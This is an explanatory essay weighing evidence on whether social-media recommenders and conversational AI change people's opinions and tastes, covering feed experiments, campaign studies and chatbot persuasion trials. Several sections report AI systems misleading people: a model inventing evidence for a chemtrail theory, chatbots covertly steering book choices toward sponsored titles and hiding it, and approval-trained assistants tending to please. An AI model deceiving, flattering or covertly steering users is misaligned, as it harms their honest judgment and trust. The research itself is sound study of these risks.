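| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every result in the middle column except the last row is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large, while none in the right-hand column is. The effects of switching the algorithm on are small by the usual convention. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Of the people who switched the algorithm on, 25% considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological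 feed.

The shift in opinion fits what the algorithm showed people. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the other feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often. Opinions changed mostly among Republicans and independents, and very little among Democrats.

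The people in this experiment adopted more conservative views on current issues without becoming more partisan or more hostile to the other side. This differs from the push toward the extremes that Russell described.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes which accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow. If the user likes those posts and follows the account, its posts also start to appear in their chronological feed. Among people who began with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed conservative accounts at the end, against 8.0% of those who didn't switch. After seven weeks, the chronological feed would also show 60% more posts from conservative accounts to those who had switched than to those who hadn't. Switching the algorithm off had no such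 effect, because people kept following the same accounts.

A made-up example shows why this matters for the experiments at Meta. Suppose an algorithm introduced a man to twenty activist accounts years ago, and reading them has since moved his opinion of a policy by 5 points out of 100. The algorithm also puts the most provocative posts at the top of his feed, which moves him by 1 more point. Researchers then switch him to a chronological feed for three months. His feed still includes the twenty accounts, so the experiment can undo at most 1 of the 6 points, and treating that as the algorithm's whole effect would underestimate it by a factor of six. Even if the researchers also removed the twenty accounts, he might keep the opinions he formed from reading them.

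A switch-off experiment thus measures the effect of stopping the algorithm, which can be much smaller than the effect the algorithm has already had. The result at Meta is consistent with the algorithm never having changed anyone's politics, but also with it having changed them years earlier.

Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some support for this explanation, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In the Meta project, researchers paid some users to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Deactivation lowered the reported net vote for Trump, although the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. But people who leave Facebook also lose their groups, their friends' news and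 the advertisements, so these experiments can't isolate the recommender's effect.

Switching the algorithm on and switching it off may also have had such different effects because they were tested on different kinds of people. People had chosen their original feeds, and those who preferred the chronological one were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured. For example, people who avoid algorithmic feeds may react more strongly when made to use one.

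The size of the effect is uncertain too. Only about 1,200 people started with the chronological feed, and the confidence interval for the index of political views runs from 0.04 to 0.21. The researchers randomized the feeds but not the accounts people followed, and they could see which accounts were followed for only about half of the participants. So it is plausible that the new accounts caused the change in opinion, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The experiment also covers only one platform during one summer, with an algorithm that happened to favour conservative posts.

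### What the experiments could not detect

None of these experiments lasted longer than about six months, while many people have used algorithmic feeds for over a decade. Cunningham roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times as large as the effect measured in the experiments at Meta, because they were short and changed only a small share of people's political content, among other reasons. With a measured effect of up to 0.03 standard deviations, the total could be as high as 0.6. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, so social media could account for a good part of the increase without the experiments detecting it.

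Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media accounts for most of the growth in polarization. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media appeared, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Partisan talk also spreads through cable television and radio, and other countries with social media haven't seen a similar rise. This evidence doesn't depend on the experiments, and it limits how large an effect they could have missed.

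The experiments also miss any effect that reaches everybody at once. They compare people whose feeds changed with people whose feeds didn't, but both groups live in the same country. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write angrier ones. Both groups will see these posts, as will people who have never opened the app, once television reports on them, so comparing the groups shows no difference. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because creators would adapt and users who had become less hostile would share fewer hostile posts. Confirming this would require assigning different algorithms to whole countries, or at least to separate social networks, and nobody has run such an experiment.

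The experiments could also miss rare but severe effects. If one person in a hundred moved by 50 points out of 100 and nobody else moved, the average would shift by half a point, a quarter of the smallest shift that Liu and colleagues could reliably detect. YouTube has over 250 million users in the United States, so 1% of them would be over 2.5 million people. Liu and colleagues looked for stronger reactions by age, education, political interest and use of YouTube and found none, but they say they could have missed a small, highly susceptible group. Such people may also be missing from the samples. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that heavy viewers of extreme content are unlikely to volunteer for experiments, and in their own data only about 1% of viewing histories were mostly far-right.

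The largest gap in the evidence is on whether recommenders change what people want. The experiments measured attitudes toward parties, policies and politicians, and none tested for changes in preferences. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found almost no earlier studies of how well ranking algorithms satisfy users' stated preferences, let alone whether the algorithms change those preferences.

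The closest thing to evidence of preference change is that people on X followed new accounts and kept following them. But Groff's objection applies here, since they may always have liked such accounts and only now discovered them. To find out, researchers could show both groups the same accounts after the experiment, with the same sample of posts from each, and ask everyone to choose among them. If the people who had used the algorithm still chose differently, that would suggest their tastes had changed. Researchers have studied tastes outside politics even less in these experiments, although people use recommenders mostly for entertainment, and a feed may more easily change someone's taste in music or clothes than their vote.

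### How weak is the record?

For typical American adults, the measured effects of platforms' own algorithms on political opinions over weeks or months range from zero to about 0.12 standard deviations. Feeds that researchers designed to change feelings moved those feelings by about 2 points in 100. These effects are much smaller than Russell or Tufekci had in mind, and the experiments on YouTube and X were large enough to detect the dramatic conversions some critics described, if they had been common. The optimist's third premise is therefore correct about political opinions in the short run, but it goes too far in including tastes, which the experiments hardly measured.

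The optimist, however, needs the stronger claim that recommenders have changed people little in all the years they have existed, and the experiments support that much less well. Most experiments on a platform's own algorithm only switched it off. The one that also switched it on found an effect from switching it on but none from switching it off. If people were easy to influence, seven weeks with a new algorithm should probably have changed them by more than 0.12 standard deviations. But the results could look much the same if feeds had changed people moderately over many years, or had changed a small minority a great deal. The earlier calculation put the chance of seeing a weak record, even if people are easily influenced, at 0.1 with good experiments and 0.5 with poor ones. For the actual experiments, the chance is somewhere in between, perhaps around 0.3, which leaves the probability that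 assistants strongly influence people at about one half.

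## Are people hard to influence whatever the system?

The experiments on feeds fit two explanations about equally well. Either people are hard to influence whatever the system (H), or recommenders are too limited a tool to influence them (A). H is the best case for optimism about assistants, because people who resist a feed would also resist an assistant. The theoretical argument for H comes from evolution, and political campaigns have tested H many times.

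### Why evolution should have made people careful

Hugo Mercier argues that people are hard to influence in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* and in an interview with 80,000 Hours. His argument builds on research into animal signals by Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listeners usually lost by believing what they heard, they would evolve to stop listening, much as animals that live in caves may lose their sight. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs are hunting them. A sick or injured gazelle can't do this, so the jump is reliable evidence that the animal would outrun the dogs, and the dogs gain by heeding it. Chimpanzees have less reason to trust one another, and they generally ignore a person who points out where something is.

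Humans rely on what others tell them far more than other apes do. Mercier infers that they must be good at telling useful messages from harmful ones, because otherwise they would have stopped listening. In his account, people first compare a claim with what they already believe, so someone who hears that there is an elephant in the backyard will doubt it. People can still accept a claim that fails this check if the speaker offers a good argument, or if they trust the speaker to know the truth and to tell it. Advertisements usually have neither advantage, because viewers suspect a conflict of interest and the advertiser has no time to argue at length.

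Mercier adds that people change their minds less when they are tired or distracted. During the Korean War, captors starved and beat prisoners and made them read Mao for hours. By his account, only about two prisoners claimed to have converted, and they dropped the claim once they could go home.

Barnes gives a more limited version of the argument in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by avoiding manipulation, so there should be few easy ways for an untrusted party to change someone's behaviour through a short interaction. Barnes also mentions MKUltra, a secret CIA programme that had little success finding methods of mind control, but suspects that it was badly run.

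Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with Mercier that people are discriminating listeners, but finds it much less convincing that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The evolutionary argument can't settle that disagreement, because it predicts that people have defences but not how often those defences fail.

### What happens when campaigns try

Election campaigns have strong reasons to change people's minds, and researchers have often measured whether they succeed. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 US field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Nine new experiments of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, also found an average effect of zero.

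Kalla and Broockman found two rare exceptions. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people long before election day, but the effect faded. They also had some success when a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding voters it could persuade. Working America, which ran the nine new experiments, found these voters by testing its message on some people early and then concentrating on the kinds of people who had responded. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. So some people can be open to persuasion even when the average effect is zero, and a campaign can find them by trial and error.

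Online political advertising has been no better at influencing people. Williams cites an experiment with 39,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, in which researchers removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

These results support H, but A predicts most of them as well, since an advertisement or a leaflet can't answer objections. The experiments on personal contact fit A less well. A canvasser can argue and reply, so conversation alone evidently doesn't guarantee influence. Votes in a general election may be unusually hard to change, though, because most voters already know which party they prefer. Mercier mentions an experiment in which 20-minute conversations with canvassers about transgender rights had a small but measurable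 effect on people's attitudes.

### Do people get the media they want?

Williams offers another reason to expect little influence. In his view, people's existing attitudes explain their choice of media better than that choice explains their attitudes. Researchers call this selective exposure. He quotes the social scientist Sacha Altay, who says that people don't fall into rabbit holes but "jump in and dig." For example, many viewers of a partisan channel who hold partisan views probably held them before they tuned in.

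Williams traces much of the demand for partisan content in the United States to education. Highly educated professionals, who run most universities, news organizations and health authorities, have moved toward the Democratic Party. Many conservatives therefore see these institutions as hostile and look for sources that agree with them. Fox News was meeting that demand before social media existed, and 57% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents still regularly get news from it.

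He also argues that social media can't easily explain why false beliefs and mistrust of experts are concentrated on the political right, since platforms don't run separate algorithms for liberals and conservatives. This point is weaker, because the same algorithm can affect two audiences differently. X's algorithm changed the opinions of Republicans and independents much more than those of Democrats.

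If Williams is right about demand, assistants will change few opinions as long as people can choose one that agrees with them. An assistant can still do harm without changing anyone's opinion, as with the man who invested in his friend's restaurant.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often treated belief in conspiracy theories as a prime example of resistance to evidence. If people are hard to influence whatever the system, a chatbot should fail to weaken these beliefs.

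*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory, and participants rated the summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had been given their reasons and told to talk them out of the theory. The others discussed an unrelated topic with it. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

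Arguing with the model lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated conversation did in the first of two studies, and by 12.3 points more in the second. After the first study's conversations, 27% of those who had discussed their theory rated it below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the others. The researchers questioned the first study's participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change since the conversation ended. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

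In 2026 *Science*, which published the article, issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error put stray rows in the public dataset. The figures above come from the original article. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data on 2,044 believers, which still show a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, who led one of the Facebook experiments, says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

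Other teams, most including some of the same researchers, have tried the method on other beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) used it in *Dialogues on Democracy* with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and those with the strongest beliefs changed the most. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that it also worked on a much older kind of theory. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a test on new theories, in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024.

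### Did people respond to reasons, or to a fluent source?

A defender of Mercier can argue that these results support his view. Mercier says that a good argument can overcome the first check, and most conspiracy theorists may never have met anyone with the patience and knowledge to answer their particular evidence. On this reading, people changed their minds because they heard good reasons, and a system with only bad reasons would fail to persuade them.

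Several experiments suggest that the persuasive effect came mostly from the arguments. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the effect persisted when people thought they were talking to a human, so it didn't depend on special respect for machines. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation, and the effect persisted in most of them. Hopkins and colleagues found no significant difference between arguments tailored to people's information and arguments tailored to their values.

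A harder test is whether a model can also persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued against the theory with some participants and for it with others. Arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points, but the difference in size was not statistically significant. Yet a fact-checking model rated about nine in ten of the theories false, along with about a quarter of the claims GPT-4o made in their favour.

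One participant gave even odds to the theory that the government controls people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft. After the standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's rating rose from 49 to 99. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and the rating fell to 10.

People in the first experiment thought the arguments for the theories were slightly better than the arguments against them. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, people rated the AI slightly higher overall when it argued against the theories. Neither result suggests that people could easily tell when the model was misleading them.

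The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for one moved 7% that far. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of the theories fell from about 12 points to under 5, while its effect against them hardly changed. But much of this drop came from the model, which sometimes ended up arguing against the theory when it had to keep to the facts. It could also mislead people with true statements by leaving out context.

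Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, offers a theoretical explanation of how people can evaluate claims sensibly and still go wrong. People compare a claim with what they know, so they can catch an error only if they know something that conflicts with it. Someone who is unsure about a theory may know nothing that contradicts an invented document, and can then judge it only by the impression the writing makes. Language models write fluently and confidently whether they are right or wrong.

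Some evidence suggests that style matters too. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports an experiment in which people were more likely to trust a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) found that people seemed just as vulnerable to misinformation in a text whether or not they attributed the text to an AI.

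The two readings are therefore compatible. People respond to reasons, as Mercier says, but during a conversation they often can't tell real evidence from invented. A good argument is one of the few things that can overcome their resistance, and a language model can produce something that looks like one on almost any subject.

Mercier could still reply that conspiracy theories are a poor test. He distinguishes beliefs that guide people's actions from beliefs they hold sincerely but rarely act on. For example, people who publicly accuse the CIA of mass murder don't usually act as though they fear it will kill them. People check such beliefs less carefully because being wrong about them has few consequences for the believer, so a chatbot may change them more easily than it could change a decision about surgery.

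The last of the 2026 experiments gives him some support. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after talking to one of four newer models, and to say how likely they were to share it. When told to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 mostly refused, but the other three models raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points. Yet with those three, the share of people willing to post in favour of their theory rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. People seem to be more careful when their reputation is at stake.

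The campaign evidence lowers the probability of strong assistant influence, while the chatbot evidence raises it. The earlier calculation can show how they might combine, again with illustrative inputs. After the experiments on feeds, the probability of strong influence was about one half. Suppose the campaign results had a probability of 0.9 if people are hard to move, 0.7 if recommenders are just a limited tool, and 0.3 if any tuned system moves people easily. The probability of strong influence would then fall to 0.43. Suppose next that the conspiracy dialogues had a probability of 0.3 if people are hard to move and 0.8 under either of the other explanations. The probability that people are hard to move would fall from 0.53 to 0.30, the probability that recommenders are just a limited tool would rise from 0.42 to 0.62, and the probability that any tuned system moves people easily would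 be the remaining 0.08. Using the chances of strong influence from the earlier table, the overall probability would be 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.62 × 0.8 ≈ 0.60. However, the chatbots in the experiments had instructions to persuade, which an assistant trained on approval does not have.

### Strangers and advisers

According to the evolutionary argument, listeners must gain on average, but a source that is usually helpful can still do them considerable harm. Suppose a woman takes 100 pieces of advice from a knowledgeable friend. Ninety-five of them save her $10 each, and five cost her $100 each. She gains $950 and loses $500, so she is better off trusting the friend than ignoring him. Evolution would favour people who trust such friends, even though some of the advice leads to expensive mistakes.

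Mercier's own account of trust makes the same distinction. People trust those who have shown competence and have little reason to mislead them. If a friend fixes your computer, you will probably ask them again the next time it breaks. But you wouldn't believe your own brother if he advised you to fold while playing poker against you. Advertisers and campaign workers are more like the brother in the poker game, since everyone knows what they want.

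An assistant can come to resemble the friend, because it answers many questions whose answers people can check and has no obvious stake in what they decide. Training on approval may give it a tendency to please, which is harder for users to see than a salesman's commission. The defences Mercier describes would then give little warning.

Barnes, who makes a similar exception for companions and assistants, points out that such a source can have a lasting influence without changing someone's mind permanently, as long as it keeps the person's trust and they come back before the effect wears off. A campaign's early persuasion fades because the canvasser leaves, whereas an assistant is available every day.

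Trust may affect how much AI changes people's beliefs. In both the 2024 and the 2026 conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more. But in the 2026 experiments, frequent AI users changed their beliefs less, so frequent use doesn't necessarily make people easier to persuade.

### People have to be listening

Mercier doubts that AI will persuade the masses, mainly because people give propaganda little attention, and a better article doesn't solve that problem. A propagandist might spend a few thousand dollars on an article and much more to promote it on Facebook, where perhaps one in a hundred of those who click will read to the end.

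The conspiracy experiments recruited people to have the conversation, so they did not depend on believers seeking it out. Suppose a chatbot lowers belief by 12 points in everyone who talks to it, but only 2% of believers would choose to. Average belief among all believers would then fall by only 0.24 points. A chatbot built to spread a conspiracy theory would likewise have little effect on average belief if few people chose to talk to it.

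Inattention limits a general assistant's influence less, because people open one to ask it something. But they also choose the subject, and someone who uses an assistant only for recipes and spreadsheets gives it little opportunity to change her view of immigration. Any influence should therefore be greatest on the matters people bring to it, such as their health, money and relationships. Most of the evidence that people are hard to influence comes from elections rather than from these matters.

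Mercier accepts that long personal conversations can change minds. He thinks the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive if he could talk to each of his readers and answer their objections. He also credits years of discussion among friends, relatives and colleagues with part of the growth in support for gay marriage. He doubted that anyone could hold such conversations on a large scale, because they take a human persuader's time and listeners have little time to give. Assistants remove the first obstacle, but they remove the second only for people who want to talk to them.

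## Does a system that writes its own arguments move people more than one that ranks existing content?

The conspiracy experiments suggest that people who ignore leaflets and advertisements may still change their minds in a conversation. If so, recommenders may have had little influence because ranking existing items is a weak way to influence people. A language model can write something new for each person, and several experiments now show roughly how much difference that makes.

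### How a catalogue limits a recommender

Suppose a man opposes a cycle lane because it would remove the bus stop outside his mother's house. A recommender has ten articles about the plan, but none mentions the bus stop. The most persuasive one, about road safety, moves his opinion by 1 point out of 100. An assistant can look up the plan and tell him that the stop will move only forty metres. If he answers that his mother can't walk that far, the assistant can tell him about a bench halfway. If its training has made it careless with facts, it can also invent the bench.

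In symbols, let f(x) be how far a message x moves this person, given everything he has read and said so far. With a catalogue C, a recommender can achieve at most

max f(x) over all x in C,

while a system that writes can achieve at most

max f(x) over all x in T,

where T is the set of all texts it could write. If the catalogue consists of articles, T contains everything in C, because the model could write out any of them word for word. The second maximum is therefore at least as large as the first.

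A bigger catalogue would only partly solve the recommender's problem, because even with an article for every objection, the man cannot tell the feed which objection is his. The feed records that he scrolled past the article on road safety, which could mean he disagreed, was bored or ran out of time. In a conversation he can state his objection, and the system can address it in its next reply.

The formula gives only an upper limit, and a real system may stay far below it. YouTube has so many videos that the best one for a given person may be very persuasive. Catalogues also contain things a language model can't produce, such as footage of a flooded street or a post by an old friend.

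Ranking alone can change opinions too. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports an experiment in which participants used a search engine to find out whether people are born gay or choose to be. The results favoured one answer for some participants and the opposite answer for others. Before searching, 135 people in these two groups agreed with the answer their results favoured, and afterwards 159 did, an increase of 17.8%. Like people who consult an assistant, these participants were reading to answer a question. Feeds may therefore have weak effects on opinion partly because of how people use them, and not only because they rank existing content.

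### Choosing a book

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of limited actions to shopping. An online shop can rank its bags and show products that customers often buy together, but it can't ask a shopper whether she carries a laptop or give her another reason to buy when she hesitates. In the experiment, people talked to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 before choosing between two products. The assistant had instructions to steer them subtly toward one without lying. About 36% of people would have chosen differently if it had steered them the other way, and 39% didn't notice any steering. But the purchase was hypothetical, and nobody shopped from an ordinary ranked list, so the experiment could not show that conversation steers people better than ranking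 does.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared the two kinds of system in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Someone who paid no attention to the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

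Each participant shopped in one of five ways:

- Search placement: an ordinary search page with ten books at a time, and the two sponsored ones at the top.
- Chat placement: a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. It described every book in neutral language taken from the catalogue.
- Chat persuasion: the same chatbot, with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
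- Labelled persuasion: the persuasive chatbot, plus a warning that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
- Concealed persuasion: the persuasive chatbot, with an added instruction to hide what it was doing.

The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Participants then decided whether to keep the book or take $1 instead, and decided again after the researchers told them which books were sponsored.

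| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 pp |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 pp |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 pp |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 pp |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 pp |

Chat placement is the most informative condition because it separates the effect of the chat window from the effect of the persuasive text. It replaced the search page with a chat window but still promoted books only by their position. Sponsored choices rose by 4.4 points, which could be chance. Chat persuasion kept the same interface and catalogue but changed what the chatbot wrote about the books, and sponsored choices rose by another 34.4 points. Most of the increase therefore came from the chatbot's words rather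 than the chat interface.

In chat persuasion, the chatbot promoted sponsored books partly by making the others look worse. It almost always praised sponsored books highly, but rarely praised the others that way. It was also much more likely to connect a sponsored book to the tastes a reader had described. It added warnings and reservations to the other books, or described them in a flat line or two that gave no reason to read them. It rarely made outright false claims. Readers chose sponsored books most often when the chatbot hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. This correlation may not be causal, because the models chose these tactics themselves and may have used them more with readers who were already receptive.

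Telling the chatbot to conceal its persuasion made it treat the books more evenly, which probably explains most of the drop in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 40.7%. People still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as with the search page, and only 14.6% said they had noticed any bias. Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with labels and a warning, but that difference could be due to chance.

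This comparison somewhat understates what ranking can do. The researchers kept sponsored books at a fifth of the display in every condition, so the search page could only change the order of the books. A real shop could show only sponsored books, and then everyone who chose a book would choose a sponsored one. The chatbot's advantage is that it can steer people while the alternatives remain in view, which makes the steering harder to notice.

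It is also unclear how much people cared about their choices. Between 30% and 39% of participants kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest in the sponsored books, since people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the money more often. But it also means that nearly two-thirds of participants valued their chosen book at less than a dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. People with such weak preferences are easy to steer. The 5-point drop after the truth came out also looks larger when compared with the share who had kept their book, since it is about one in seven of them.

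### Arguing about politics

People usually care more about their political opinions than about which e-book they get. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments on changing those opinions, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. They had to exchange only two rounds of messages but averaged seven, which took about nine minutes.

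Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model instead of talking with it. Comparing the two comes close to testing writing against ranking, because a recommender could show such a message to anyone. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5, so the message must have moved people by about 7 points and conversation by about 10. The fixed text therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, though among people who had agreed to read it.

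Smaller studies have not always found even that advantage. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with content made by people. In August 2025 they showed some Americans a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others heard the same case from one of four chatbots. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement the team had tested earlier. An earlier experiment with an older model had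 found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the chatbots' advantage may have come with newer models.

Existing content again achieved much of the chatbot's effect, about two-thirds of it on immigration. The chatbots also had more time. In a typical conversation they wrote over 600 words, several times what a speaker can say in a minute.

Votes seem harder to change than opinions on policies, but chatbots have had some success with votes too. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward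 her. This shift is modest, but Lin and colleagues describe their effects as larger than researchers typically find for video advertisements.

### How long the effects last

A month after their conversations with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 British experiments still showed 36 to 42% of the original change. In the election experiments, about a third of the change remained after more than a month.

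*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human persuaders on ten British policy questions, then contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is small enough to be chance.

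An effect of 1.9 points is close to the shift of just over 2 points that Piccardi and colleagues found after a week with a reranked feed. The comparison is loose because the two experiments measured different attitudes. Still, most of the difference in effect between a chatbot and a feed disappears if people have only one conversation and then return to their daily lives. Nobody in these experiments talked to the chatbot about the same question week after week, as some users of assistants may do.

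### Is it the tailoring or the volume?

Evidence from political persuasion gives little support to the idea that a chatbot is more persuasive the more it knows about a person, which many people feared after Cambridge Analytica. The example of the man with the bus stop does suggest this, because he changed his mind when the assistant answered his own objection.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalization. In one, the model saw the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it. The other two trained either the chatbot or a model that chose its replies on data that also included age, gender, party and other personal details. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for messages tailored to the recipient.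 *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* offers a possible reason, which is that microtargeting helps only if different groups respond differently to the same message, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

These results fit Simon's doubts about microtargeting, but they don't refute the argument about limited actions, because the chatbots without personal data could still respond to what people typed. The comparison with personalized chatbots tested only the benefit of knowing more about people at the start. Tailoring may also matter more for tastes than for politics. In the book experiment, connecting a book to a reader's stated preferences was one of the three tactics that best predicted that the reader would choose a sponsored book.

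The amount of information seems to matter more in politics. In the 2025 experiments, models prompted to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, while models prompted only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Models were generally more persuasive under prompts that led them to make more checkable claims.

The contest with human persuaders tested this explanation more directly. It included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had weeks to prepare. They moved people by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the models did. Later, 43 of the debaters came back after eight hours of practice with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at each point. They then moved people by 9.7 points, still about 4 points less than the AI.

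Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the models to human speed and length. An unrestricted model wrote almost 300 words per message and began to reply in under a second, while the restricted one wrote about 55 words and took a minute and a half, as the debaters did. The restricted model made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. But it still moved people by nearly 10 points, so volume is a better explanation for the AI's advantage over the debaters than for why either of them persuaded anyone.

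Chen and colleagues found that a prompt to supply information made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but OpenAI's models less persuasive. GPT-5 raised agreement by 20.4 percentage points when it could argue as it liked and by 11.0 with the information prompt. Across the 4,790 conversations they analyzed, citing sources and numbers did not predict larger changes of opinion, but urging people to take a concrete action did. Supplying facts may make a model more persuasive if it would otherwise say little, and less persuasive if it already has a more effective approach.

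### What happens when a system selects the most persuasive replies

A program can rank replies that a model has just written, so recommenders and writers overlap. Hackenburg and colleagues built such a system in their 2025 experiments. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's belief. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the person saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

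This selection added 2.32 points to the effect of two open-source models. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9 and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, selection added only about 0.63 points on average. The researchers suspect that those models write more uniform candidates, which leaves less to choose from. For example, if twelve replies would move someone by between 4 and 10 points, with an average of 7, a perfect ranker gains 3 points over the average. If the range is 6.5 to 7.5 with the same average, it gains at most half a point. The same limit applies to a feed whose posts all have about the same small effect on a reader.

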